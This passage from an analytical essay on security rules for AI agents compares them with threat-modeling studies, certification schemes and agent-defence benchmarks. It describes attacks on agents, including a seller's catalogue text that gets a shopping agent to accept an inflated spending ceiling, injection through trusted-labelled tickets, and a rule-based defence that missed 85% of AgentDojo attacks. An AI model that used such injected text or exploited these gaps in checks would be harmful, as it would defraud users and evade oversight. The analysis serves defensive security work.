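### Cards and imaginary attackers

A method that relied more on imagination than STRIDE does might find more threats. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared STRIDE with two such methods. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is a deck that prompts a group to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about the people an attack would affect. Persona non Grata, from DePaul University, has the group invent specific attackers and work out what each would do. One of the institute's examples, based on a real case in Australia, is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a town, failed to get a job there and now wants revenge.

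*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a study in which none of the three methods tested led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The study had more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned another and applied it to the other system.

Teams using Security Cards collectively found the most types of threat, but their lists could differ greatly from one team to another. STRIDE teams' results also varied a lot. Persona non Grata teams found a narrower range of threats but agreed with each other more. With some methods, no team found certain types of threat.

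Mead therefore distinguishes whether a method can find a threat at all from whether a given team using it will report that threat. A company that hires one team needs to know what that team will report. Supporters who point to a threat that somebody once found with the method show only that the method can find it. The same distinction applies to agent rules. A skilled user may get the right answer about a difficult case by reading [B] as broadly as Meta intended, but this is little evidence of how often an ordinary product team would do so.

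### Looking for the worst threats first

In an ordinary STRIDE analysis, people list all the threats they can find, then rank them and discard many as unimportant. In an alternative called eSTRIDE, they rank what needs protecting before they look for threats. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, which Tuma had helped to develop, at two companies in the car and truck industry. Teams found threats at about the same rate with both methods, but the teams using eSTRIDE found about twice as many high-priority threats.

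At the first company, a large truck maker, the teams analysed an app that lets a driver update the software in a truck's control unit from a phone. Tuma and colleagues use this system to illustrate the shortcut. Altering the software on its way to the truck would be serious, while seeing or delaying it would matter much less. A risk-first team therefore looks for ways to tamper with the software between the company's storage and the truck, and skips eavesdropping and denial of service along that route. At the second company, which develops self-driving technology, the teams analysed a system for testing car components.

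| Company and method | Correct threats | Of high priority | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker, STRIDE | 12 | 4 | 3 h 50 min |
| Truck maker, risk-first | 13 | 8 | 5 h 10 min |
| Self-driving company, STRIDE | 40 | 6 | 7 h |
| Self-driving company, risk-first | 32 | 15 | 5 h 45 min |

The risk-first team took longer than the STRIDE team at one company and less time at the other. Across both companies, the STRIDE teams found 10 high-priority threats in 10 hours and 50 minutes, and the risk-first teams found 23 in 10 hours and 55 minutes.

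The difference is striking, but the study was very small. It had 15 participants, two of them students who only observed. Each method had one team per company, so one unusually good team could account for much of the result. The lead inventor of the winning method was among the researchers who assigned the final priorities, although they checked the less clear-cut cases with the companies.

The study did not count overlooked threats, but comparing the two teams' findings gives a minimum. At the truck maker, the teams together found eight high-priority threats, and the STRIDE team missed four. At the self-driving company, the teams together found 17; the STRIDE team missed 11 and the risk-first team missed 2. Any threats that neither team found would add to these counts.

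The overlap also allows a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ threats and have m in common, the corresponding estimate is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The truck maker's teams had 6 threats in common, which gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats in all. The self-driving company's teams had 14 in common, which gives about 91. By these estimates, each team found between 35% and 50% of the threats in its system. The formula assumes the teams' findings were independent. The estimate is too high if the teams' methods led them to different threats, and too low if some threats were easy for everyone to spot. Still, the result suggests professionals overlook a large share of threats too.

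### What expertise adds

Most participants at the truck maker had security training or considered themselves experts, while nearly all those at the self-driving company were novices. The novices found about twice as many correct threats per hour. This doesn't mean they were better at finding threats, because the two companies analysed different systems and the novices rarely discussed whether an attack was feasible. The experts did, sometimes at such length that they got stuck on a single threat.

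Experts were better at judging which threats mattered. Almost half of the threats they found were high priority, compared with 29% for the novices. When the STRIDE teams ranked their own threats, the experts agreed with the researchers' priorities 73% of the time, while the novices agreed with them 32% of the time. The novices mostly erred by rating threats too high.

Experts' reports can also be too vague to use. The truck maker's STRIDE team wrote of one threat, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked," without saying how. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the same sessions, left 15 such entries out of the calculation and so reported that 100% of the team's threats were correct. The 2021 paper counted those entries as errors, which lowered the figure to 44%.

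Other evidence from practitioners concerns accuracy more than completeness. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a case study by Stevens and colleagues at an organisation that had never used threat modeling. They taught 25 practitioners a risk-first method called Center of Gravity, and the participants' results were highly accurate. The students who analysed the newspaper system were also right about most of what they reported. High accuracy means that a team can act on the reported threats without wasting much effort, but the report may still be incomplete.

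### Automated STRIDE on a payment protocol

A language model doesn't get tired halfway through a long checklist, so it might avoid the students' main problem. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Mandate* on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an AI shopping agent buy things for a user. The protocol uses signed documents called mandates to record what the user has authorized, such as the maximum price.

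The researchers first compiled a catalogue of 48 threats with MAESTRO, a framework for systems with several agents. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to perform a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to set up the protocol. The tool used GPT-5.3 and produced 124 threat scenarios. A second model, GPT-5.5, compared these with the catalogue. The researchers checked every match by hand and changed one.

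| Family of threats | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting what the agent understands or the mandate means | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Acting with someone else's authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Compromised software, services or directories | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or mixing up transaction records | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
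| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least partly, and 40% fully. Partial coverage means the tool identified the main failure and its effect but missed a detail specific to the protocol. That might be enough for a team that needs to know where to look, but a team that has to write the fix may need the missing detail.

The tool did best on false authority, which STRIDE has traditionally covered, and missed four of the ten threats in the family that includes prompt injection. The counts are small, but the pattern is plausible for a method that predates AI agents.

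The tool's 33% miss rate and the students' 64% don't show that automation beats students, because the two studies measured misses against different lists of threats. The newspaper study used Microsoft's published catalogue, while the payment study used a list its own researchers had written. Those researchers also gave STRIDE-GPT the same descriptions of the protocol's stages and security properties that they had used themselves, which probably increased the agreement. Two outside annotators confirmed that all 16 missed threats were genuine and distinct from the covered ones. None of the 124 scenarios revealed a threat missing from the catalogue, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because both analyses started from the same description.

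A team can run the tool many times at little cost, and different runs may find different threats, an advantage the study did not test. Newer models may also find more threats than GPT-5.3 did. Someone would still have to read the results, and 124 scenarios is already a long list.

One attack that Aviv and colleagues built shows what a list of threats adds to a verdict. A user asks the agent to buy a camera for at most $50. The seller claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". A careless update has weakened one of the agent's own checks, so the check accepts this claim. The user sees an expected price of $50 with a ceiling of $80, trusts the explanation and approves. The seller then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

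The Rule of Two would require supervision for this agent, because it reads sellers' text, can spend the user's money and acts on the outside world. The user does supervise the agent, but the attack still succeeds. The threat analysis leads to a more specific fix, which is for software to reject any maximum above the user's stated limit.

### What carries over to agent rules

None of these experiments asked people to apply the lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two or the two-property rule. Their percentages are shares of the threats in a design, not miss rates for those rules.

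The two are connected by the number of threats in a design. Suppose a design contains k serious threats and a team finds each one with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k

and the chance of finding all of them is

r^k

If a design has five serious threats, a team with the newspaper study's average of r = 0.36 has an 89% chance of finding at least one and a 0.6% chance of finding all five. Even with r = 0.9, it would find all five only 59% of the time. These figures assume that findings are independent, though in practice some teams are much better than others and some threats are much easier to spot. But the gap between finding one threat and finding all five is large enough that an incomplete analysis is still a good way to show that a design needs work and a poor way to show that a repaired design is safe.

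This matters for agent rules because many agents that pass will have failed at first. If a team removes the one capability that broke a rule and then treats the agent as safe, it is relying on the rule to find all the threats, which even much longer methods do badly.

The students' results probably apply fairly well to product teams, since developers who assess agents are often not security specialists either. There is less evidence about specialists. The truck maker's experts ranked threats much better than the novices did, and that skill should also help them decide whether an agent's access is sensitive under [B]. However, one of the two expert teams missed half of the known high-priority threats.

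The difference in length is harder to allow for. Omissions in the newspaper study came mainly from a checklist too long to finish properly, but a person answering three questions is unlikely to skip one. A team using a short rule can still miss a threat because it answers a question wrongly, as when it labels a ticket tracker as trusted, or because the rule doesn't cover that threat. For example, STRIDE includes denial of service, which prompts its users to consider an attacker who keeps the claims agent busy with paid lookups, while the Rule of Two doesn't prompt even careful users to consider this.

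Of the methods tested, risk-first analysis is the most similar to an agent rule, because it also ignores some threats on purpose. Its results at the two companies are the best experimental support here for using a short rule to decide where to look first. That support is limited, because the risk-first teams decided what to skip only after spending 1¼ to 2⅓ hours working out which assets mattered in their particular system, while the Rule of Two skips the same things for every agent. This may be the right choice for an agent whose worst danger is a stolen customer list but the wrong one if the worst danger is an emptied database, and the team would have to do some of the longer analysis to find out which applies.

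A direct test of the agent rules would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could collect agent designs that attackers have successfully exploited, mix them with others that have withstood thorough attacks, and ask teams to judge them. Some teams would use a rule, some STRIDE, some both, and some only their own judgement, all with the same amount of time. Researchers would then measure the share of dangerous designs that each group passed and the share of safe ones it flagged. If a rule's true miss rate were 20%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 60 dangerous designs.

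## Whether passing a security checklist predicts fewer breaches

A checklist can miss most threats to a system and still prevent most breaches if attackers mainly use the few ways in that it closes. The British government designed its Cyber Essentials certificate on this principle. More than a decade ago, its analysts investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them, according to the NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials*.

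The five Cyber Essentials controls are firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, its board signs off the answers and an outside assessor reviews them. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The scheme covers only internet-based attacks that use publicly known tools.

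### What the five controls stop on paper

The government paid for a Lancaster University study of how well the controls protect against that kind of attack. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) assessed whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each of 200 randomly chosen, publicly listed software vulnerabilities. It also identified which of the 200 applied to four real firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel.

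| Vulnerabilities | Stopped | Partly stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 131 | 61 | 8 |
| The 137 that applied to at least one firm | 95 | 40 | 2 |

The government's technology ministry, DSIT, later summarised the study as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. That figure includes vulnerabilities the controls only partly stopped. They fully stopped 66% of the whole sample and 69% of the vulnerabilities that applied to the firms. In nearly all the partial cases, an attacker could get in until a manufacturer released a patch.

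The researchers in this study did not carry out real attacks, because these might have disrupted small businesses. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later account of the same work by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, stresses that the results depend on almost perfect adherence to the controls and that firms often install updates late. The study also left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. Its finding that none of the vulnerabilities would be mitigated without the controls overstates what a typical firm gains, since the hotel already had automatic updates and antivirus software before certification was discussed. The study is good evidence that the list of controls suits its purpose, but it does not show whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches.

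### Insurance claims and who gets certified

The evidence closest to actual breaches comes from insurance claims. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that small and medium-sized firms with Cyber Essentials certification were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. A year later, the reported figure was 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate, and NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) put it at 92%. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said the government could now "prove" the scheme's benefit. But IASME, the scheme's operator, announced the 92% figure in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) without giving the number of firms or claims, or the method.

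Without a method, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the kind of organisation that gets certified. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 0.5% of years and careless firms in 5%, and the certificate changes nothing. If 95% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the rest, certified firms will claim at a rate of about 0.7% a year and the others at 4.1%. A useless certificate would then go with 82% fewer claims. (These rates are invented.)

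DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) somewhat supports this explanation. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Holders rated how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. DSIT suspects that some holders overrated themselves. However, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so many holders did not get certified simply out of an interest in security.

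DSIT relied largely on what people said about the scheme instead of comparing breaches. It reasoned that successful attacks are infrequent and that organisations may not disclose them. Counting the attacks that organisations notice can also mislead. In an earlier survey that DSIT cites, 50% of certificate holders said attackers had targeted them in the past year, twice the share among other organisations. Holders may be more attractive targets, or they may be better at noticing attacks. Breaches can also lead to better security. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organisations over time, found that those hit by a damaging incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls afterwards.

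The financial company St James's Place asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. This is a better comparison in one respect, because the businesses did not volunteer for certification. However, the company compared them only with their own past, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop.

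The importance of selection depends on who is using the certificate. If only careful firms bother to get certified, the certificate helps a customer find a careful supplier even if it improves nothing. A firm deciding whether to pay for certification needs to know what it would change. Certification can also do more good while becoming a weaker sign of a careful supplier. In November 2026 the government introduced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The discount may have this effect if it attracts careless firms.

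Only 1.1% of applicants fail Cyber Essentials, according to the NCSC brochure, so any improvement has to come mostly from what organisations fix before or while they apply. One large company told DSIT that the scheme had alerted it to 500 or 600 outdated machines that nobody would otherwise have tracked. Similarly, when teams restrict an agent until it satisfies a rule, the changes they made are more informative than the fact that it passed.

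Selection would have to be very strong to explain the entire 92% gap, and the Lancaster study gives a plausible reason why the controls would help. The certificate probably predicts fewer claims and probably causes some of the reduction, but the published figures cannot show how much. *Mind the security gap*, a study of the scheme's weaknesses, notes that British organisations have suffered high-profile compromises even while certified.

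### Chromium's Rule of 2

Meta modelled its rule partly on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium adopted the rule in 2019, as Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, notes. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have no more than two of these properties:

- Untrustworthy inputs: data from an unverified source, or in a format too complex to process reliably.
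- An unsafe implementation language, such as C or C++, in which a programming mistake can let data overwrite the wrong part of the computer's memory.
- High privilege, such as being able to do anything the computer's user can do.

An attack that needs untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege might start with a malicious image on a web page. The browser's image decoder, written in C++, has a bug that lets the image make it write past the end of its allocated memory. This overwrites part of the running program with the attacker's data and lets the attacker take control of it. If the decoder has high privilege, the attacker now has access to the user's files and accounts. Rust, a memory-safe language, would prevent the overwriting, and a sandbox would give the hijacked decoder access to very little. The developers could also accept images only from a source the browser can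 verify cryptographically.

A reviewer can answer all three questions largely from the proposed code. The language and the source of the data are visible in the code, and the process that will run it determines its privilege. The language can mislead a reviewer, because certain Android functions look like Java, a safe language, but pass the work to C++, and Rust programmers can switch off the language's protections in marked sections. Chromium's document includes instructions for labeling both.

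Chromium's security team generally refuses a change that has all three properties. Developers then have to redesign it, for example by decoding a PNG image in a sandbox and passing only the plain pixels to the privileged part of the browser. Chromium acknowledges on its memory safety page that the rule is preventing developers from shipping features. It makes an exception for two well-tested libraries, which it trusts to handle hostile data at high privilege. Some older code also still breaks the rule, including the part of the browser that handles network traffic on Windows.

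Google does not appear to have published a direct measurement of the rule's effect, such as the number of serious bugs in comparable code before and after, but it has published evidence that the rule addresses the right problem. As of March 2019, about 125 of 130 public bugs with the highest severity rating (96%) were obviously due to memory corruption, the type of mistake the rule covers. Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium* adds that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell steadily as Google introduced safer languages there. This supports using safer languages, which is one way to comply with the rule, though the evidence comes from a different product. The case for the Rule of 2 therefore rests mainly on how the attack works, as does the case for the lethal trifecta.

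### Passes that left serious problems

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the card industry's security standard, and online shops use approved scanning services to show that they do. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a test shop with deliberate vulnerabilities and submitted it to such services. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanners certified merchants that still had major vulnerabilities.

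The researchers then wrote their own scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This figure doesn't give the miss rate of the approved scanners, because it is a share of websites rather than of certificates. It also doesn't measure breaches, and many of these sites may never have had one.

A better scanner would not help if the standard itself leaves gaps. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong in an organisation that complied perfectly. Six researchers read three US security standards line by line and identified 148 security problems of varying severity. Organisations that use the standards then assessed 49 of these problems. They confirmed 36 in their own systems, thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere, and did not support the remaining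 three. Organisations did not assess the other 99 problems, so the total of 148 is less certain.

Compliance experts confirmed to the researchers that organisations often use the standards literally as checklists. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, and had mixed success in getting their findings acted on. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations adding their own security measures to fill the gaps, which is sensible but requires them to know the gaps exist.

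Neither project measured breaches, and an organisation that follows a flawed standard may still be much safer than one that follows none. Their results are therefore compatible with the Cyber Essentials insurance figures. But the results are evidence against the stronger claim that a system which passes has no serious problems left.

An agent rule can fail in both of these ways. A team can misapply the rule, for example by overlooking that the insurer's payment system is sensitive. A team can also apply the rule correctly and still miss an attack that the rule doesn't cover, such as the paid lookups.

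### Conditions for trusting a pass

These cases suggest that a pass deserves more trust when the check supports a narrow claim, it covers things a reviewer can observe, someone other than the party seeking the pass enforces the check, and the attacks it is meant to stop do not change faster than the check does.

| Check | What a pass can reasonably claim | What the reviewer sees | Who can refuse |
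|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium's Rule of 2 | A memory bug in this code is unlikely to be disastrous | The proposed code | Chromium's security team |
| Cyber Essentials, basic level | Common attacks from the internet will mostly fail | The organisation's answers and documents | An outside assessor |
| Payment-card scan | The website meets the card industry's requirements | The website's responses to a scan | An approved scanning service |

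The conditions come from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested them as predictions. Some of the evidence also fits them badly. Cyber Essentials has the most encouraging outcome figures, even though its basic level relies heavily on self-reporting. The card scanners are outsiders and still passed vulnerable shops. An outside reviewer evidently also needs the skill to find the problem and a reason to refuse. A scanning service may lack that reason if it depends on the merchant's business.

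The trifecta's claim is suitably narrow because it concerns only data theft. The Rule of Two is also meant to prevent harmful actions, and three questions are less likely to cover all of those. Both claims become much too broad if a team reports only that its agent "passes", without saying which risks the checklist covers.

Agents are also harder to observe than browser code, because a team often cannot tell from the agent itself whether an input is trusted or a system is sensitive. Network access is easier to check, because the team can have the agent's machine try to contact an unapproved address and see whether the connection fails. A pass based on a tested network block therefore deserves more confidence than one based on calling the inputs trusted, even though both agents have only two of the three properties.

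Neither agent rule specifies who should enforce it, so the people who build an agent can also label it and declare that it passes. A company could follow Chromium and require its security team to approve every new combination of tools, or use software to block any tool that would complete a forbidden set. It would probably face the same complaints about delayed features. Meta's exception for supervised agents weakens enforcement further if the supervisor is the agent's user, who wants the task finished. In Anthropic's experiment, testers in roughly that position approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

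An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent will always need some way to send it out, just as an attacker who exploits a memory bug needs a language that permits one. But researchers keep finding new ways to do this. Running the agent on a machine with no network connection blocks all of them, including those nobody has thought of, while a list of permitted domains needs regular review. The Rule of Two needs review more often, because [C] also covers changing state, and any new tool may add a way to do that.

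Cyber Essentials is revised every year to keep up with change. Since April 2026, an organisation fails automatically if it leaves multi-factor login switched off on a cloud service that offers it, or takes more than 14 days to install an update that fixes a high-risk flaw (Heaton, 2026, *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright*). Yearly revisions may be enough for a scheme that covers known flaws and common tools. In *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), the NCSC still calls the fundamentals the best way to repel many of the common attacks it sees. But an agent whose owner adds tools every week has to be checked again whenever its tools change.

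By these standards, the trifecta compares well with Chromium's rule when a security team enforces the trifecta by cutting off the agent's network access. The Rule of Two compares poorly with Chromium's rule when an agent passes because of its builders' labels or its user's approval. Many real passes will fall between these two cases.

No one seems to have published incident rates for agents that pass either rule and agents that fail. A company with many agents could avoid the selection problem in the insurance data by introducing a rule first in randomly chosen teams and comparing their incident rates with those of the other teams. If 2% of agents suffer a serious incident each year and the rule halves that, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could run such a trial alone, but an insurer or a large agent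 provider might be able to.

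## How a rule decides what gets tested and what gets ignored

A security team with a week to test an agent has to choose which attacks to try. If the team has just assessed the agent using the lethal trifecta, it will probably try to make the agent leak private data. It is less likely to check whether the agent could delete its own backups, because none of the trifecta's three properties suggests that test. A rule can therefore affect an agent's security even if nobody trusts its result, because it influences which attacks people test.

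### Gaps that people don't notice

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Theirs divided the reasons a car might fail to start into six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Some saw the whole tree, and others saw it without three of the main branches. The researchers told all the students that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

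In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree omitted those three branches should have put about 46.8% under "other" but put only 14% there. They gave most of the difference to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The paper also reports results for professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience.

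| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the whole tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | "Other" as they estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the same branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. The researchers called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but these figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. Only 29 mechanics took part, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still didn't fully adjust. A security specialist would probably notice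 more of what an agent rule leaves out than a product manager would, but not all of it.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is close to false assurance, because the danger seemed smaller when fewer of its causes were listed.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also tested two others. The categories may be ambiguous, so someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably put some of its faults under "battery". People may also find the tree credible and trust whoever drew it to have included the main causes. Trust could matter even more for agent rules, since a product team has good reason to think that Meta knows which risks are important.

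Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with agent rules, and estimating percentages on paper is different from testing a product. But the results cast doubt on whether a general warning that the list is incomplete would help. The students had such a warning and a branch for everything else, and they still underestimated what was missing. Meta's statement that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes may be just as easy to overlook. A specific question, such as whether the agent can delete something nobody can restore, would probably work better.

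The way a list divides dangers also matters. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. A test plan with separate lines for leaks through links, images and emails, but only one line for all destructive actions, could make leaks look like the bigger problem for any agent.

### Threats that assumptions remove

Analysts also leave threats out on purpose, by writing down assumptions that shorten STRIDE's long list of combinations. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) classifies 640 such assumptions from 96 analyses of the same system, an online service that delivers documents like invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the analyses and experienced practitioners wrote five.

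| What the assumption did | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded a threat | 351 (58.3%) | 28 (73.7%) |
| Explained why a threat applied | 144 (23.9%) | 7 (18.4%) |
| Changed a threat's priority | 95 (15.8%) | 1 (2.6%) |
| Unclear | 12 (2.0%) | 2 (5.3%) |
| Total | 602 | 38 |

Across both groups, 379 of the 640 assumptions (59%) excluded threats. One example was "Encryption keys are stored safely", which rules out every attack that begins with a stolen key.

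Excluding threats is often sensible, and most of the assumptions were at least plausible. The researchers judged only 39 of the students' 602 assumptions clearly implausible, but these came from 23 students, so a quarter of the students' analyses contained at least one. For instance, someone assumed that delivery status reports would be useless to an attacker, although the reports show who has received and read a document.

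The study did not measure how many real threats people missed because of these exclusions. Students who wrote more assumptions did not report noticeably fewer threats, which suggests that the exclusions may have made them miss few threats or that careful students wrote more of both. Five experts are also too few to show that experts in general exclude more.

A wrong exclusion is hard to correct if nobody recorded what it excluded. About 70% of the students' assumptions gave only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without saying which threats it affected. If someone later discovers that the passwords are not encrypted, the document doesn't show which part of the analysis to redo.

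Van Landuyt and Joosen told participants to skip denial of service and elevation of privilege so that the exercise would fit into two and a half hours. This was reasonable for a study of assumptions, but a company that skipped them to save time would never consider the paid-lookup attack on the insurer's claims agent, however thoroughly it checked the other four categories.

Labelling an agent for the Rule of Two has the same effect as an excluding assumption, but on a larger scale. A team that labels Jira as trusted excludes every injection through a ticket from its analysis. If that label turns an [ABC] agent into a [BC] agent, the team may stop looking for injections at all. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the assumption and its effect on the analysis. A team could write, "We count Jira tickets as trusted, so nobody has tested injections through them." A colleague who knows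 that customers' emails become Jira tickets could then see the problem.

### A defence built around one set of harms

The software that protects agents can have the same gaps. Developers write its rules with certain harms in mind and usually test it on a benchmark that contains those harms. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows how badly such a defence can do when the harms change. The title refers to harm that an agent does to the organisation that deploys it, rather than harm that a criminal does to others with the agent's help.

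The Nous system checks an agent's actions against 46 fixed rules, asks a language model about actions the rules don't settle, and searches files and sequences of actions for signs of an attack. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests to help with crimes such as hacking and harassment, Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios and blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it caught only 4 of the 27 attack goals.

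A company that knew only the first result would have been far too confident. By the usual statistical calculation, catching 176 out of 176 means the true miss rate is very probably below 2%. But this calculation applies only to new scenarios of the same kind, and the miss rate on AgentDojo was 85%.

Zhang and Jiang blame the fixed rules, which they derived from AgentHarm. Those rules cover tools for running shell commands and reading files, but AgentDojo's agents send money, send email and update calendars. On their own, the rules caught 1 of the 27 goals. The part of Nous that searches files and sequences of actions added nothing, because it looks for suspicious shell commands. On a benchmark the researchers built themselves, the same part raised detection of hijacked agents from 43% to 93%.

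To check this explanation, they gave both benchmarks to an ordinary language model with a short instruction to say whether an action might harm the user:

| Defence | AgentHarm: harmful scenarios caught | AgentHarm: harmless scenarios blocked | AgentDojo: attack goals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous | 100% | 0% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Ordinary language model | 63% | 16% | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The ordinary model did about equally well on both, so Zhang and Jiang conclude that AgentDojo's attacks are not inherently harder to recognise. The comparison doesn't fully support this. On AgentDojo, they showed the ordinary model a description of the attacker's goal instead of the action the agent was about to take. A goal such as sending the user's bank details to a stranger is easy to recognise as an attack, but a payment to an unfamiliar account number may not be. The ordinary model also saw the user's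 request, while Nous did not.

Nous might therefore have failed because of its rules, because it lacked information, or both. When the researchers added the user's request to Nous's input, it caught only 8% of the attacks, but this trial used just 12 tasks and pasted the request in as plain text. The study also used only 27 goals, so the true detection rate on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 33%. Nobody adapted the attacks to the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed even more often. The researchers' own benchmark is weak evidence because they wrote it after tuning Nous, and one person labelled every scenario.

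The fall from 100% to 15% is too large for these limits to explain. The reverse could also happen. A team whose agent failed the trifecta could buy a filter that stops data theft, then quote the filter's success rate as if it covered fraudulent payments.

### A rule that flags 98 agents out of 100

A rule that flags nearly every agent does little to help a team decide which one to examine first. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (June 2026) reported that independent researchers assessed 100 agents on the market and found that nearly all had the conditions for one hostile document to take them over.

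The original, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), found the lethal trifecta in 98% of the agents it scored. All three lead authors list an affiliation with Adversa AI, which sells security testing and protection for agents. Contributors also came from Cisco, CrowdStrike and the US standards agency NIST. The researchers may well be independent of the companies whose agents they scored, but Adversa AI benefits if buyers believe that almost every agent needs more protection. The company announced that 98% of the agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box".

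This goes further than the evidence. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the scores describe each agent's documented default settings. A safer setting that customers have to switch on themselves, such as Lockdown Mode, would therefore not change the result. The method defines the trifecta much as Willison does, so a positive result shows only that an agent has the capabilities that make a theft possible. Whether an attack would work also depends on how well the model resists injections.

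The report is also inconsistent about the third property. Alongside the 98% figure, it defines the property as the ability to execute tools, which is broader than being able to send data out. A few lines later, it says some classes of agent, such as contained conversational bots, score better because they lack one of the three properties. But by its own count, only two of the 100 agents lack one, a general assistant and a data engineering agent. The exact percentage is less reliable than it looks, but the broad finding is plausible because the researchers chose popular finished products, which tend to need all three properties.

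Suppose the 98% figure is right and half of the agents are dangerous. Even if the rule catches every dangerous agent, only 50 of the 98 it flags out of 100 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance that an agent is dangerous from 50% to about 51%. A rule that flags half of all agents provides 1 bit of information per verdict, while one that flags 98% provides about 0.14 bits on average.

The scoring system shows the same problem. It gives any agent with the trifecta at least 4.8 out of 10 for how exposed it is to attack. Since this minimum applies to 98 agents, it can do little to rank them, and the researchers have to rely on other factors. They sort the agents into four groups by exposure and defences:

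| Group | Exposure to attack | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Giants | High | Weak | 40% |
| Tight Operators | Low | Strong | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Low | Weak | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | High | Strong | 11% |

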